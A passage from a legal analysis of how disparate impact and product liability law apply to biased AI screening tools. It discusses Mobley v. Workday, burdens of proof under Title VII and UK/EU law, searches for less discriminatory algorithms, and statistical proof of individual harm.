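
Clara Watson, a Black teller at a bank in Fort Worth, Texas, sought promotion four times and lost each time to a white candidate. The bank had no formal criteria and left the choice to its supervisors. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court held that disparate impact law covers subjective decisions like these as well as tests and diploma requirements. But four of the eight justices who took part added that a claimant must identify the specific practice that caused the disparity. A majority adopted that rule the next year in *Wards Cove*.

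Congress kept the rule in the 1991 Act but added an exception. If a claimant shows that the elements of a decision-making process "are not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. An official memorandum on the Act gives the example of Alabama's prisons, which measured guards' strength by requiring a minimum height and a minimum weight.

The Fair Housing Act has no such exception. In *Inclusive Communities*, Texas had approved tax credits for 49.7 per cent of the homes proposed in areas where fewer than a tenth of residents were white, and for 37.4 per cent in areas where at least nine-tenths were. The Supreme Court required "robust causality", meaning that a claim fails unless the claimant can identify a policy of the defendant that causes the disparity. The claimant, a Dallas group, then lost before the trial judge because it had blamed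 the state's use of discretion in general.

"Robust causality" makes most sense as a requirement that the defendant's practice caused the difference in outcomes, even if that difference began with a disparity the defendant didn't create. Duke Power didn't create the racial gap in high school graduation, but it was liable because its diploma requirement turned that gap into a gap in jobs. An AI company could likewise be liable for a model that learned its skew from other people's past decisions, though it might quote the Court's aim of protecting defendants from liability for "racial disparities they did not create".

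### A model, a prompt, a cut-off and a recruiter

Suppose an employer rents a language model, has it score applicants against a prompt describing the ideal candidate, rejects everyone who scores below 80 out of 100 and lets a recruiter choose among the rest. Which of these steps is the employment practice being challenged?

The recruiter's effect is the easiest to separate, provided that the employer recorded who got past the software. Under *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), an employer can't excuse a biased model by having recruiters favour the disadvantaged group among the applicants who get past it. In that case, Black candidates passed a written test at 68 per cent of the white candidates' rate. The state then promoted so many of the Black candidates who passed that their overall promotion rate was higher than the white candidates'. The Supreme Court held that the Black candidates who had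 failed could still sue over the test.

Changing the cut-off can change the disparity even if the scores stay the same. Suppose older and younger applicants' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, but the older group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. If the employer advances the top half of younger applicants, 42 per cent of older ones pass, a ratio of 84 per cent, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If it advances only the top 5 per cent of younger applicants, about 3.3 per cent of older ones pass, and the ratio drops to 65 per cent.

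An expert with access can run the same applications again and change one element at a time, which nobody could do with Watson's supervisors. Companies will therefore argue that the 1991 exception never applies to software. But the effects of the elements don't always add up. Suppose the expert tries two models and two prompts, and measures how far older applicants fall behind younger ones:

| Model | Prompt | Gap |
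|---|---|---|
| Alternative | Neutral | 1 point |
| Alternative | Employer's | 2 points |
| Current | Neutral | 2 points |
| Current | Employer's | 8 points |

Replacing the model would remove six points of the eight-point gap, and rewriting the prompt would also remove six. The expert can't divide the gap between them, because the two shares would add up to 12 points. In such a case, a court should treat the model and prompt together as one practice. There is also a good argument for treating them this way if the company refuses the access needed to run the comparison, because the claimant then can't separate their effects.

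### When nobody knows why

An expert may find the responsible element but be unable to explain its effect. The claimants in *Essop*, the British case about a civil service promotion test, had this problem. Pass rates differed by ethnic group and by age, and the rate for candidates aged 35 or over was 37 per cent of the rate for younger candidates. The Court of Appeal had ruled that the claimants must prove why the test disadvantaged their groups.

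Lady Hale, writing for the UK Supreme Court, reversed that ruling. She held that a causal link between the test and the disadvantage was enough, even if the reason for the disadvantage lay in social conditions outside the employer's control. She contrasted this with direct discrimination, where the reason for the treatment is the main issue. She also thought a wise employer would monitor the effects of its practices and see what it could change.

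This approach suits AI because even a model's builders often can't explain a skew that they can easily measure. If claimants had to explain the skew, companies would be safest from lawsuits when they used the systems they understood least. To find out whether it can justify using a model, an employer can check whether the scores predict job performance, even if it doesn't know how the model produces them. If they don't predict it, the employer can stop using the model.

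The approach is less helpful when the system keeps changing. The Home Office's candidates all had to pass the same assessment, so it was clear what had produced the results. If an employer changes its model, prompt and advertisements in the same month, a new disparity may reflect a change in who applied. An explanation is then useful evidence. If the expert finds that the new model penalises career gaps, the court has a reason to attribute the disparity to the model.

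US law may differ from *Essop* less than the phrase "robust causality" suggests. In the Boston hair-test case, the officers made their initial showing without proving why Black officers tested positive more often. They only had to connect the disparity to the test.

### A software vendor as the employer's agent

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading US case on whether the company behind a screening tool can be liable. Courts have so far ruled only on what the claimants may try to prove, and none has found that Workday's software disadvantages anyone.

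Workday first argued that employment discrimination statutes don't apply to it because it sells software and isn't the applicants' employer. Those statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. This applies whether the vendor uses people or software to perform that function.

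Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out every applicant who attended a historically Black college. The lawyer conceded that employers who didn't know about this couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination, which meant that nobody would be liable for it unless the vendor was.

Lin also said that a vendor isn't an employer's agent if its software takes no part in choosing whom to hire, as when the employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and removes everyone over 40. The distinction is sensible, but it gives vendors a reason to add settings that make their products look more like spreadsheets. It also leaves the position of general-purpose model developers unclear. If an employer pastes résumés into a chatbot, the chatbot's developer has in some sense participated in the decision but never agreed to act for the employer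 in hiring. A court would probably hold only the employer responsible.

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose, because awareness of a policy's harmful effects doesn't prove intent. She let the disparate impact claims continue. Employers in many industries had rejected Derek Mobley more than 100 times, so she thought it plausible that Workday's tools shared a component that disadvantaged people like him, even though customers configured the tools differently.

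That was enough to start discovery, but it is weak statistical evidence. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives figures for 2024 that the claimants attribute to a Workday witness: more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application independently had that chance, about one applicant in 2,700 would get 100 rejections in a row. But if Mobley chose competitive jobs where each application had a 2 per cent chance, the probability of 100 straight rejections would be more than one in eight. People with long runs of rejections are also the most likely to sue. To show an age disparity, the claimants need to know how younger applicants did.

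### One tool and thousands of employers

In May 2025 Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed as a *collective action*, which people in a similar position can choose to join. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the claimants had to make substantial allegations of a unified policy, a fairly low standard. Lin accepted Workday's AI recommendation system as that policy.

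Workday objected that employers can switch its AI features off and that the features' effects would differ between employers. Lin replied that in nearly every large impact case, the effect is stronger in some regions or departments than in others. She relied partly on *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court wouldn't let women sue together over many managers' separate decisions but said a biased test given to every applicant would be different. Shared software makes the practice much easier to identify than it was in Watson's bank.

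Lin also held that applicants who want a court to stop the practice don't have to prove that they would have got the job, because having to compete on unequal terms is a sufficient injury. Their qualifications may still matter if they ask for damages.

On 6 March 2026 Judge Lin ruled that job applicants can bring impact claims under the age discrimination statute. Workday had pointed out that Congress tried and failed to amend the statute to cover applicants (HR Dive, 2026). Lin was more persuaded by the EEOC's longstanding view that it already covers them. In July she refused to allow an immediate appeal because it wouldn't "materially advance" the end of the case, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The age claim is still vulnerable, since the appeals court for the West Coast could later side with the two appeals courts that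 have excluded applicants. The race, sex and disability claims don't depend on whether the age statute covers applicants.

A ruling on 22 June may matter more for other vendors. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law, which makes an agent directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. The claimants don't have to show that each of Workday's customers is also liable. The law can also protect applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters.

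Lin also let one applicant argue that the software can infer illness from signs such as employment gaps. In Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Workday denies the allegations and says its technology "looks only at job qualifications". Even if true, this doesn't fully answer the claim, because work history is a qualification that can also be a proxy for illness.

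In September the claimants asked to bring a class action on behalf of everyone affected. In November Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that the three disputed features came from two different companies, which trained them on different data. If so, the claimants will find it harder to treat the features as one practice, though they could still challenge each one separately.

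Workday also says the claimants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. Most applications end that way everywhere, so this comparison hurts the claimants' case less than it seems to. The court needs to know whether older applicants fall further behind younger ones when a feature is on. Suppose employers with the feature interview 10 per cent of younger applicants and 7 per cent of older ones, while employers without it interview 10 and 9 per cent. If the two groups of employers are otherwise similar, the feature accounts for two points of the three-point gap. Comparing the same employers before and after they switched the feature on would be better still.

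The claimants' bigger problem is that, according to Workday, their expert hasn't analysed age, because the data they obtained doesn't include it. The expert also declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing suspects the company is narrowing the case to settle it. A settlement would leave open whether the tools have a disparate impact.

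### Who can see the skew and who can fix it

A developer can run paired audits on its model before anyone uses it, and may be able to see scores from many customers, but it often doesn't know the applicants' race or age, or whom the employer hired. An employer that deploys the model knows whom it hired and may have asked applicants about their race, but it sees only its own applicants and usually can't examine the model.

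The developer can retrain the model for every customer at once, while the deployer can rewrite the prompt, move the cut-off, hide names or stop using the tool. It would be reasonable to hold the developer responsible for a skew that appears under ordinary settings, since its own tests should have found it, and the deployer for any further skew that its own settings add. A deployer that learns of a skew and keeps using the tool should share responsibility for the whole skew.

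Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts draw a graph of how developers, deployers and users each contributed to a harm, and use it to apportion blame. The graph would help a judge establish who chose the model, the prompt and the cut-off. But it couldn't show one correct way to divide the blame in the example above, where either the developer's model or the employer's prompt can account for six points of the eight-point gap. Either company could have removed most of the gap alone, so holding each liable for the whole gap would be fairer than letting each blame the other.

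An employer should remain liable to applicants even if the developer is mostly at fault, because the employer chose to let the software decide and can demand test results before buying it. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from defending themselves against discrimination claims by pointing to their use of AI, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

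The employer may find it hard to recover its losses from the developer. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that Title VII gives an employer no right to recover part of the damages from a union that shared in the discrimination. The same reasoning would probably protect a developer, so the employer would have to rely on its contract with the developer.

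### When each employer has too few applicants

Suppose 500 employers use the same tool with the same settings, and each screens 200 younger and 200 older applicants. On average, the tool advances 30 per cent of the younger group and 25 per cent of the older. At a typical employer, this gap is only 1.1 standard deviations. About 100 of the 500 employers would find a statistically significant gap, and at about 65 of the 500 the older applicants would do better. Most of the 500 could truthfully tell a court that their records show no significant disparity.

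Together, the records would leave no doubt. But an expert shouldn't simply add up all the applicants, because that can create a disparity where none exists. For example, one employer might advance half of its applicants and another a tenth. If 800 younger and 200 older people apply to the first, and 200 younger and 800 older people apply to the second, 42 per cent of all younger applicants advance but only 18 per cent of older ones, even though each employer advances both groups at the same rate.

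The expert can avoid this with the *Mantel-Haenszel test*, which compares people within each employer before combining the results:

z = (sum of the shortfalls) / √(sum of the squared standard deviations).

In the example with 500 employers, each advances about 110 of its 400 applicants. If age made no difference, 55 of those 110 would be older applicants. The average is 50, a shortfall of five per employer and 2,500 in total. The standard deviation is about 4.5 at each employer and about 100 for all 500 combined, so the total shortfall is about 25 standard deviations.

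A skew in figures pooled across employers is strong evidence against the developer, whose tool they all use. It should also count against each employer that used the same settings, even if that employer's own figures are inconclusive. The Supreme Court allowed similar reasoning in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), which concerned height and weight rules for Alabama's prison guards. National figures showed that the rules would exclude about 41 per cent of women and less than 1 per cent of men, and the Court accepted them without a count of the women who had actually applied. A model with fixed settings resembles such a rule if the employer's applicants are similar to those of the other employers. If an employer has written its own prompt, the pooled figures are much weaker evidence about its system, and the claimant's expert would need to test that version directly.

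## Who must prove what

An employer may have a good reason for using a screening tool that produces a skew, so tracing the skew to the tool isn't enough to win the case. Under Title VII, each side has something to prove, in a fixed order. If the evidence on a point is evenly balanced, the side with the burden of persuasion loses.

### The three steps under Title VII

The claimant must first prove that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by proving that the employer refuses to adopt a *less discriminatory alternative*, which is another practice that would serve the employer's legitimate needs with a smaller disparity.

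*Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (EEOC, 1964) uses the word "demonstrates" for what a party must do at each step, and defines it as meeting both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion.

Congress added this wording in response to the salmon cannery case, *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). In that case, the Supreme Court held that the employer only had to produce evidence of a business justification. The claimant then had to persuade the court that the justification failed. The justices reasoned that claimants normally carry the burden of persuasion in federal court, including in cases about intentional discrimination. They conceded that some of their earlier opinions could be read differently.

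Congress moved the second burden back to the employer in the *Civil Rights Act of 1991*, finding that this decision had "weakened the scope and effectiveness of Federal civil rights protections".

| Question | Burden of persuasion under *Wards Cove* | Burden of persuasion since 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the practice cause a disparity? | Claimant | Claimant |
| Is it job-related and necessary? | Claimant, once the employer has produced evidence | Employer |
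| Is there a less discriminatory alternative? | Claimant | Claimant |

Suppose one expert testifies that a model's scores predict job performance, another testifies that they don't, and the judge finds them equally convincing. The employer now loses on that point, which the claimant would have lost in 1990.

Congress left the third burden with the claimant and said that the law on alternatives should be as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*. This set aside the Court's statement in that case that an alternative must be "equally effective", but it left in place an earlier opinion in *Watson*, the bank teller's case, in which four justices said that an alternative's cost matters. So it is still unclear how much less effective or more expensive an alternative can be.

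### The hair test returns

The Boston police officers who had failed a hair test for cocaine proved a disparity in 2014. Their case then went through the other two steps and returned to the same appeals court in December 2016, where Kayatta again wrote the opinion.

The police department won on the second step. Everyone agreed that officers shouldn't use drugs, so the dispute was about whether the test was reliable enough to help with that. The officers' experts said that it couldn't always distinguish taking cocaine from touching it, and that Black hair, especially after certain cosmetic treatments, was more likely to absorb traces from outside. Kayatta accepted that a jury could believe this. But a test doesn't have to be perfect to serve an employer's needs, and nobody had challenged the negative results, which were more than 98 per cent of the total.

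A state commission had already overturned most of the dismissals, because a positive hair test alone wasn't good enough evidence to fire someone. Kayatta saw no contradiction, because the commission had considered whether the test justified dismissing a particular officer, while the question under Title VII was whether the test helped the department to have a drug-free force.

The officers did better at the third step. They proposed that the department keep the hair test but give random urine tests to anyone who failed it, and punish only those who also failed a urine test. A urine test detects cocaine for about two days and a hair test for up to 90, so the urine tests would have to continue for about three months. The department already used urine tests to monitor officers who had admitted drug use and returned to work. Kayatta held that a jury could find this alternative just as good.

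The department objected that the officers had no statistics on the alternative's impact. Kayatta replied that plaintiffs don't always need them. If an employer chooses staff by height, choosing by coin toss instead would obviously produce a smaller gap between men and women. Likewise, if the hair test wrongly accused some Black officers and the urine tests would clear them, using the urine tests would have to reduce the disparity.

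The officers also had to show that the department had refused the alternative. Their only evidence was a June 2003 statement in which their expert proposed it. Only officers whom the department punished after receiving the proposal could go to trial. The trial took place over six days in 2018, according to *Righting a Wrong* (2024), an account by the officers' law firm, WilmerHale. The city dropped the hair test in 2021 and later paid $2.6 million to three officers and a cadet, the Associated Press reported in *Boston pays $2.6M to Black police officers who alleged racial bias* (2023).

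For AI cases, the timing may be the most useful part of the ruling. A claimant who suspects that a screening tool discriminates should propose a specific alternative in writing as early as possible, because an employer that ignores the proposal has arguably refused it. Some changes, such as hiding names from the model, would obviously shrink a gap that names cause. But a replacement model may have a larger gap, so the claimant would need to test it.

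The officers' solution would be harder to apply to hiring software. An employer could have a person check only the applicants its software rejects. Boston would have had to retest fewer than 2 per cent of its officers, but hiring software often rejects most applicants, so checking them all could cost as much as not using the software.

### Is an accurate model justified?

An employer will usually defend its model by showing that it predicts well. Under the test Kayatta applied, a practice is valid, and so passes the second step, if it "materially enhances" the employer's ability to pick people who will do the job better.

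An accuracy figure doesn't always show whether a model improves an employer's decisions. If 27 of the 55 positive hair tests on Black officers and cadets in Boston were wrong and every negative one was right, the test would have been correct in more than 99 per cent of the 4,222 cases. But a department that tested nobody and declared everyone clean would have been almost exactly as accurate, with 28 errors instead of 27. The test would have been useful because it found the 28 drug users. When one outcome is rare, a court should ask how much better the employer's decisions are with the model than without it.

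The court should also ask what the model predicts. Many hiring models learn from recruiters' past decisions. If a model matches those decisions 90 per cent of the time, that shows only that it can imitate the recruiters, who may have been biased or bad at their jobs. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a study that compared test scores with supervisors' ratings of their staff, because nobody could tell what the supervisors had been rating. An employer that validates a model against similar ratings has the same problem. Sales figures, error rates or length of service would be better evidence, although employers have these only for people they hired.

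Even if the scores predict performance, the employer may have to justify its cut-off separately. Philadelphia's transit authority required applicants for its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, and about 60 per cent of men and 12 per cent of women passed. Fitness is plainly relevant to police work, and the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* framed the dispute as being about what an employer must show to defend a particular passing score. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held in *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999) that the score must reflect the minimum needed to do the job successfully. Under that standard, an employer that rejects everyone below 80 out of 100 has to explain why someone with 75 couldn't do the work. The Boston court's test is easier for employers, and the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title VII would be easier still.

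### Finding an alternative

The third step looks promising for claimants in AI cases, because developers can often train many models that are equally accurate but treat groups differently. Researchers call this *model multiplicity*. Changing random choices in training, such as the order of the training examples, can change which applicants a model selects without reducing its overall accuracy.

But a claimant needs data, computing power and expertise to produce such a model, and she may be unable to get the records, for the circular reasons described earlier. If the employer rents a general language model, she should start with the cheaper option of running the same applications with a different prompt, a rival's model or a lower cut-off, and comparing the results with any evidence of job performance the employer has produced. She can't propose separate cut-offs for each race or sex, because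 Title VII bans them.

The harder case is a large model that a company trained on its own data. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose a way to show that a better model exists without building it. They describe each model by its *loss*, a measure of how wrong its predictions are that penalises confident mistakes most, and by the gap between the average scores it gives two groups. The lowest achievable loss for each size of gap forms a curve called the *Pareto frontier*. On the curve, a smaller gap means a higher loss. If the company's model is well above the curve, a less discriminatory alternative exists.

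Tracing the curve directly would mean training many large models. Cen and colleagues derive a formula for it instead, which in simplified form is

lowest loss = A + B / N^α + B / D^β + f(gap),

where N is the size of the model and D is the amount of training data. The important feature is that f, which gives the curve its shape, doesn't depend on N or D. Larger models and more data move the whole curve down without bending it. The claimant's expert can therefore learn its shape from small models:

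1. The company provides test data, a small sample of its training data, and estimates of its model's size and how much data it used.
2. The expert trains small models that minimise their loss plus a penalty for the gap between groups. Changing the weight of the penalty produces models with different gaps.
3. She plots the models and fits the formula to the best ones.
4. She puts the company's N and D into the formula to predict the curve for a model as large as the company's.

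Suppose the company's model has a loss of 0.40 and a gap of 8 points. The best small models have a loss of 0.46 with an 8-point gap and 0.47 with a 3-point gap, so narrowing the gap by five points raises the loss by 0.01. If the formula predicts that a model of the company's size could reach 0.38 with an 8-point gap, it should reach 0.39 with a 3-point gap. That model would be more accurate and less discriminatory than the company's.

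The full formula has seven unknown constants, so Cen and colleagues say that as few as seven small models could be enough. Seven is the bare minimum, because an expert who fits seven constants to seven models has no other models to check the fit against. In their experiments, Cen and colleagues tried 100 penalty weights and trained three models for each.

Those experiments used 10,000 invented cases, each described by 20 numbers. The formula fitted well, though not perfectly, as the models grew. However, the researchers didn't vary the amount of data, and several sets of constants fitted about equally well. Real applications contain free text and sometimes video, and the company's model may be thousands of times larger than anything the claimant can train. An opposing expert would reasonably ask for evidence that the formula still works with such data and much larger models.

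Cen and colleagues call the method conservative because someone could always find better models than the expert's, which would put the company's model even further from the true curve. This reasoning holds only if the extrapolation is right. They also suggest that an expert might choose a curve lying entirely below her results, since no real model can beat the frontier, and that choice makes the company look worse.

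Two other features of the method could cause trouble in court. It compares groups' average scores, which can match even when fewer people in one group pass the employer's cut-off. It also allows models that use an applicant's group as an input. An employer that scored applicants partly by race would probably violate Title VII, so the expert should trace the curve using only models without that input.

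The law also requires the claimant to show that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative, which is hard to show when nobody has built the alternative model. Cen and colleagues accept that courts may not find their evidence sufficient, but suggest that it could at least support a request for the company's data or model. That is probably the best use for it now.

### Should the company have to search?

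In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) propose requiring companies to look for alternatives before they use a model, which would avoid much of this difficulty. They argue that a company can't call its model necessary if an equally accurate one with a smaller impact is available, so to prove necessity at the second step, the company should have to show that it made a reasonable search.

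The practical case for this is strong because the developer already has the data and the computers, and often trains several versions of a model anyway. A search before launch can also prevent the harm, while a claimant's search begins only after people have lost jobs or loans.

Companies reply that a search could go on forever, since the next model might always be slightly fairer. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) quotes a financial services blog complaining that nobody had proposed any limit, and then proposes one. The developer decides in advance what it costs to train another model and how much a one-point reduction in the gap is worth. It then keeps training models until it can show, with high probability, that the expected benefit of training another is less than the cost.

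For example, if another model costs $1,000 and each percentage point of improvement is worth $20,000, the developer can stop once the expected improvement falls below 0.05 percentage points. In tests on public credit and housing data, about 60 models, and sometimes fewer than ten, were enough to reduce the expected improvement to hundredths of a percentage point.

This is a good answer for models that are cheap to train, but retraining a large language model 60 times would be far too expensive. The rule also depends on the value of a point. A regulator or court should set that value, because a company that set it at $1 could stop searching almost immediately. The rule covers only repeated runs of one training procedure, so a company could complete the search without ever considering whether to penalise career gaps at all.

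Claimants can also abuse a search for a less discriminatory algorithm. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) point out that someone who has all the records can construct a rule that accepts exactly the people in the old data who did well, and everyone in the new data. The rule would have 100 per cent accuracy on the old data and zero disparity on the new data, but no employer could use it. They conclude that courts must judge whether an alternative would work on future applicants, partly by whether it is reasonably simple. A judge could have a neutral expert withhold some records until both sides have committed to their models.

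The main legal objection to moving the burden is that Congress put the burden of proof at the third step on the claimant. If every employer had to disprove alternatives at the second step, the third would have little purpose. Some companies also fear that looking for a model with a smaller racial gap will lead to a claim of intentional discrimination, and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion suggests it could.

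A legislature could instead divide the burden of proof. The company would have to produce a record of a reasonable search for better alternatives to the parts of the system it controls. For a developer, that means the model, and for an employer, the prompt and cut-off. The claimant would still have to persuade the court that a better alternative existed, but if the company had no record, the court could presume that a search would have found a better alternative. This would give companies a reason to search without requiring them to prove that no better model exists anywhere.

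### The burden in UK and EU discrimination law

UK and EU law already put more of the burden on the defendant in discrimination cases. Under section 136 of Great Britain's Equality Act, a claimant must prove facts from which a court could conclude, if there were no other explanation, that discrimination occurred. The court must then rule for the claimant unless the defendant proves that it didn't discriminate. The EU's equality directives contain the same rule.

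The rule matters most in cases of direct discrimination. In a US case about intentional discrimination, the employer usually only has to give a legitimate reason for its decision, and the claimant must persuade the court that the reason is false. Suppose a paired audit shows that a model rejects the same résumés more often under names common among Black people. A British tribunal could infer discrimination from that, and the employer would then have to prove that race played no part in the decision, which is very hard when nobody can explain the model.

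The claimant still needs those first facts. In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), a Nigerian-born postman had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 other jobs at the company, mostly in IT. Royal Mail didn't call as witnesses the people who had rejected him. He lost in the UK Supreme Court, which held that he still had to prove facts suggesting discrimination and that the tribunal was free to draw no conclusion from the missing witnesses. A long run of rejections by software, like Derek Mobley's, would probably not be enough either.

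The EU's Court of Justice has been more willing to hold secrecy against a company. In *Danfoss* (1989), women at a Danish manufacturer earned less on average than men, and the pay system was so opaque that no employee could tell why. The court held that if a woman showed such a difference across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its system didn't discriminate. That reasoning suits an opaque AI model well. In *Meister* (2012), the court held that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whom the company had hired, but that a refusal to give her any information could count as evidence of discrimination.

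In indirect discrimination cases under UK and EU law, the defendant must prove that its practice is proportionate, and the court considers as part of that test whether a less harmful practice would have been enough. There is no separate third step, so an employer bears most of the burden that Title VII places on the claimant. The English Court of Appeal held in *Hardys & Hansons v Lax* (2005) that the employer doesn't have to rule out every conceivable alternative, so a claimant is still wise to suggest one.

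### The Product Liability Directive

Some skews injure people. Suppose a symptom-checking app tells women having heart attacks to rest at home more often than it tells men to. A woman who follows this advice and suffers lasting damage may have a claim under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. The directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An older model can also be covered if a later update changes it substantially.

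The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, except where the property or data is used only for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, or breaches of privacy or discrimination in themselves, so a rejected job applicant must rely on other laws.

Under the directive, the claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. Statistics from an outside audit could be enough to obtain such an order. The court must presume that the product is defective if the company doesn't comply with a disclosure order, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned.

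A skew that shows only across thousands of cases is hardly an obvious malfunction. The EU's AI Act may supply some of the safety rules, but it gives no specific guidance on which kinds or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). A claimant with good statistics might therefore struggle to show that the app broke a rule.

If the technology is so complex that the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove her case even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court must then presume that defect or link unless the company proves otherwise.

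Member states must write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026. A directive doesn't bind private companies until a national law applies it, so a claimant should check whether her country has passed one. Courts must interpret existing national law to fit the directive where they can, but they can't rewrite that law. Great Britain keeps its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which doesn't clearly cover software. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive with similar help for claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

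Once a claimant has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused her injury if the defect typically causes that kind of injury. This could help the woman with the heart attack, since bad advice about symptoms typically leads to late treatment. But the company can rebut the presumption, perhaps by arguing from her own statistics that she, like the programmer in Lhasa, would probably have had the same result without the skew.

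## Compensating people when no single case can be proved

The woman with the heart attack and the programmer in Lhasa have the same problem. Good statistics can prove that a system harmed some of its users without showing which ones, but courts normally award damages only to people who can prove their own loss.

### The attributable share

The *attributable share* is the fraction of harmful outcomes among the people exposed to a skew that would not have happened without it. If p₁ is the rate of harm with the skew and p₀ is the rate without it, then

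attributable share = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

The probability that the Tibet phrase caused any given flaw is (27.2 − 19) / 27.2, or 30 per cent, which is too low for the programmer in Lhasa, or anyone else with a flawed file and no better evidence, to win. Yet if ten such programmers sue and their cases are independent, a court could be 97 per cent sure (1 − 0.7¹⁰) that the phrase caused at least one of the flaws. *Aggregation and Law* describes a similar puzzle within a single lawsuit. A claimant with two independent claims against a driver, each 40 per cent likely to be true, loses both, although there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one is true.

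The share exceeds 50 per cent only when the skew more than doubles the risk. Courts have long used this arithmetic in lawsuits over drugs and chemicals. According to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2011), some courts let a jury find that a chemical caused a claimant's disease if exposure more than doubles the risk. Some also reject claims when the increase in risk is smaller, while others treat the threshold as a starting point and also consider other evidence about the claimant.

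The Tibet phrase raised the programmer's risk by a factor of only 1.43, but she could strengthen her case by ruling out other causes. In the manual's example, half of the cases of a disease not caused by the chemical have a genetic cause. If a patient can rule out that cause, a factor of just over 1.5 is enough. By the same reasoning, the programmer would have to rule out about 57 per cent of the ordinary causes of flawed code, perhaps by showing that her task was too simple for most of the usual mistakes.

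The average may also hide large differences between tasks. Suppose the phrase has no effect on 40 of CrowdStrike's 50 tasks, but raises the rate of vulnerable code from 19 to 60 per cent on the other ten. The overall rate is still 27.2 per cent. The attributable share is 41 / 60, or 68 per cent, for a programmer with one of those ten tasks, and a programmer with any other task has no claim.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have a more basic criticism of the doubled-risk rule. If a chemical brings forward a disease that people would have developed later anyway, the number of extra cases understates how many people it harmed. Rates can also understate harm from an AI system, because they show only the net effect. In the test of 14 hiring models, GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about 2,400 applications under Black-coded names. It accepted 953 of these, about 40 per cent, when they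 carried a white-coded name. In 443 other pairs, it accepted only the application with the Black-coded name. The net difference is 510 applications, which suggests an attributable share of 21 per cent. Some of the differences within pairs may be random, so the true share could be lower than 40 per cent, but it is at least 21 per cent.

### Buses and gatecrashers

Even a share above 50 per cent may not be enough to establish liability. One night in 1941, a bus forced Betty Smith's car into a parked vehicle in Winthrop, Massachusetts. She couldn't say whose bus it was, but Rapid Transit was the only company licensed to run a bus route on that street. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), the state's highest court ruled against her. It accepted that the odds might favour her account, but said this wasn't enough because a private or chartered bus could also have used the street.

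In *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), the law professor Laurence Tribe adapted the case to ask whether a company that runs four-fifths of the blue buses in town should pay for an accident caused by an unidentified blue bus. Shaviro writes in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice* that a verdict for the claimant would seem to minimise the risk of error. Tribe objected that the company would then pay for every unexplained blue bus accident, although it caused only four-fifths of them. He also thought claimants should have to explain why they had found no better evidence.

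The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave a more troubling example in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people watch a rodeo, and only 499 of them have paid. Any given spectator is therefore slightly more likely than not to be a gatecrasher. If that were enough to establish liability, the organiser could win against all 1,000 people, including the 499 who had paid.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that courts need evidence with a causal connection to the event. If a bus hits a car, a witness names the bus company because she saw the bus, but the company's share of the town's buses is the same whichever bus hit the car. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), Enoch, Spectre and Fisher propose a related test called *sensitivity*, which checks whether the court would still have reached its finding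 if the finding were false. If another company's bus had hit the car, a reliable witness would probably have said so, but a court relying on market share would still have blamed the same company.

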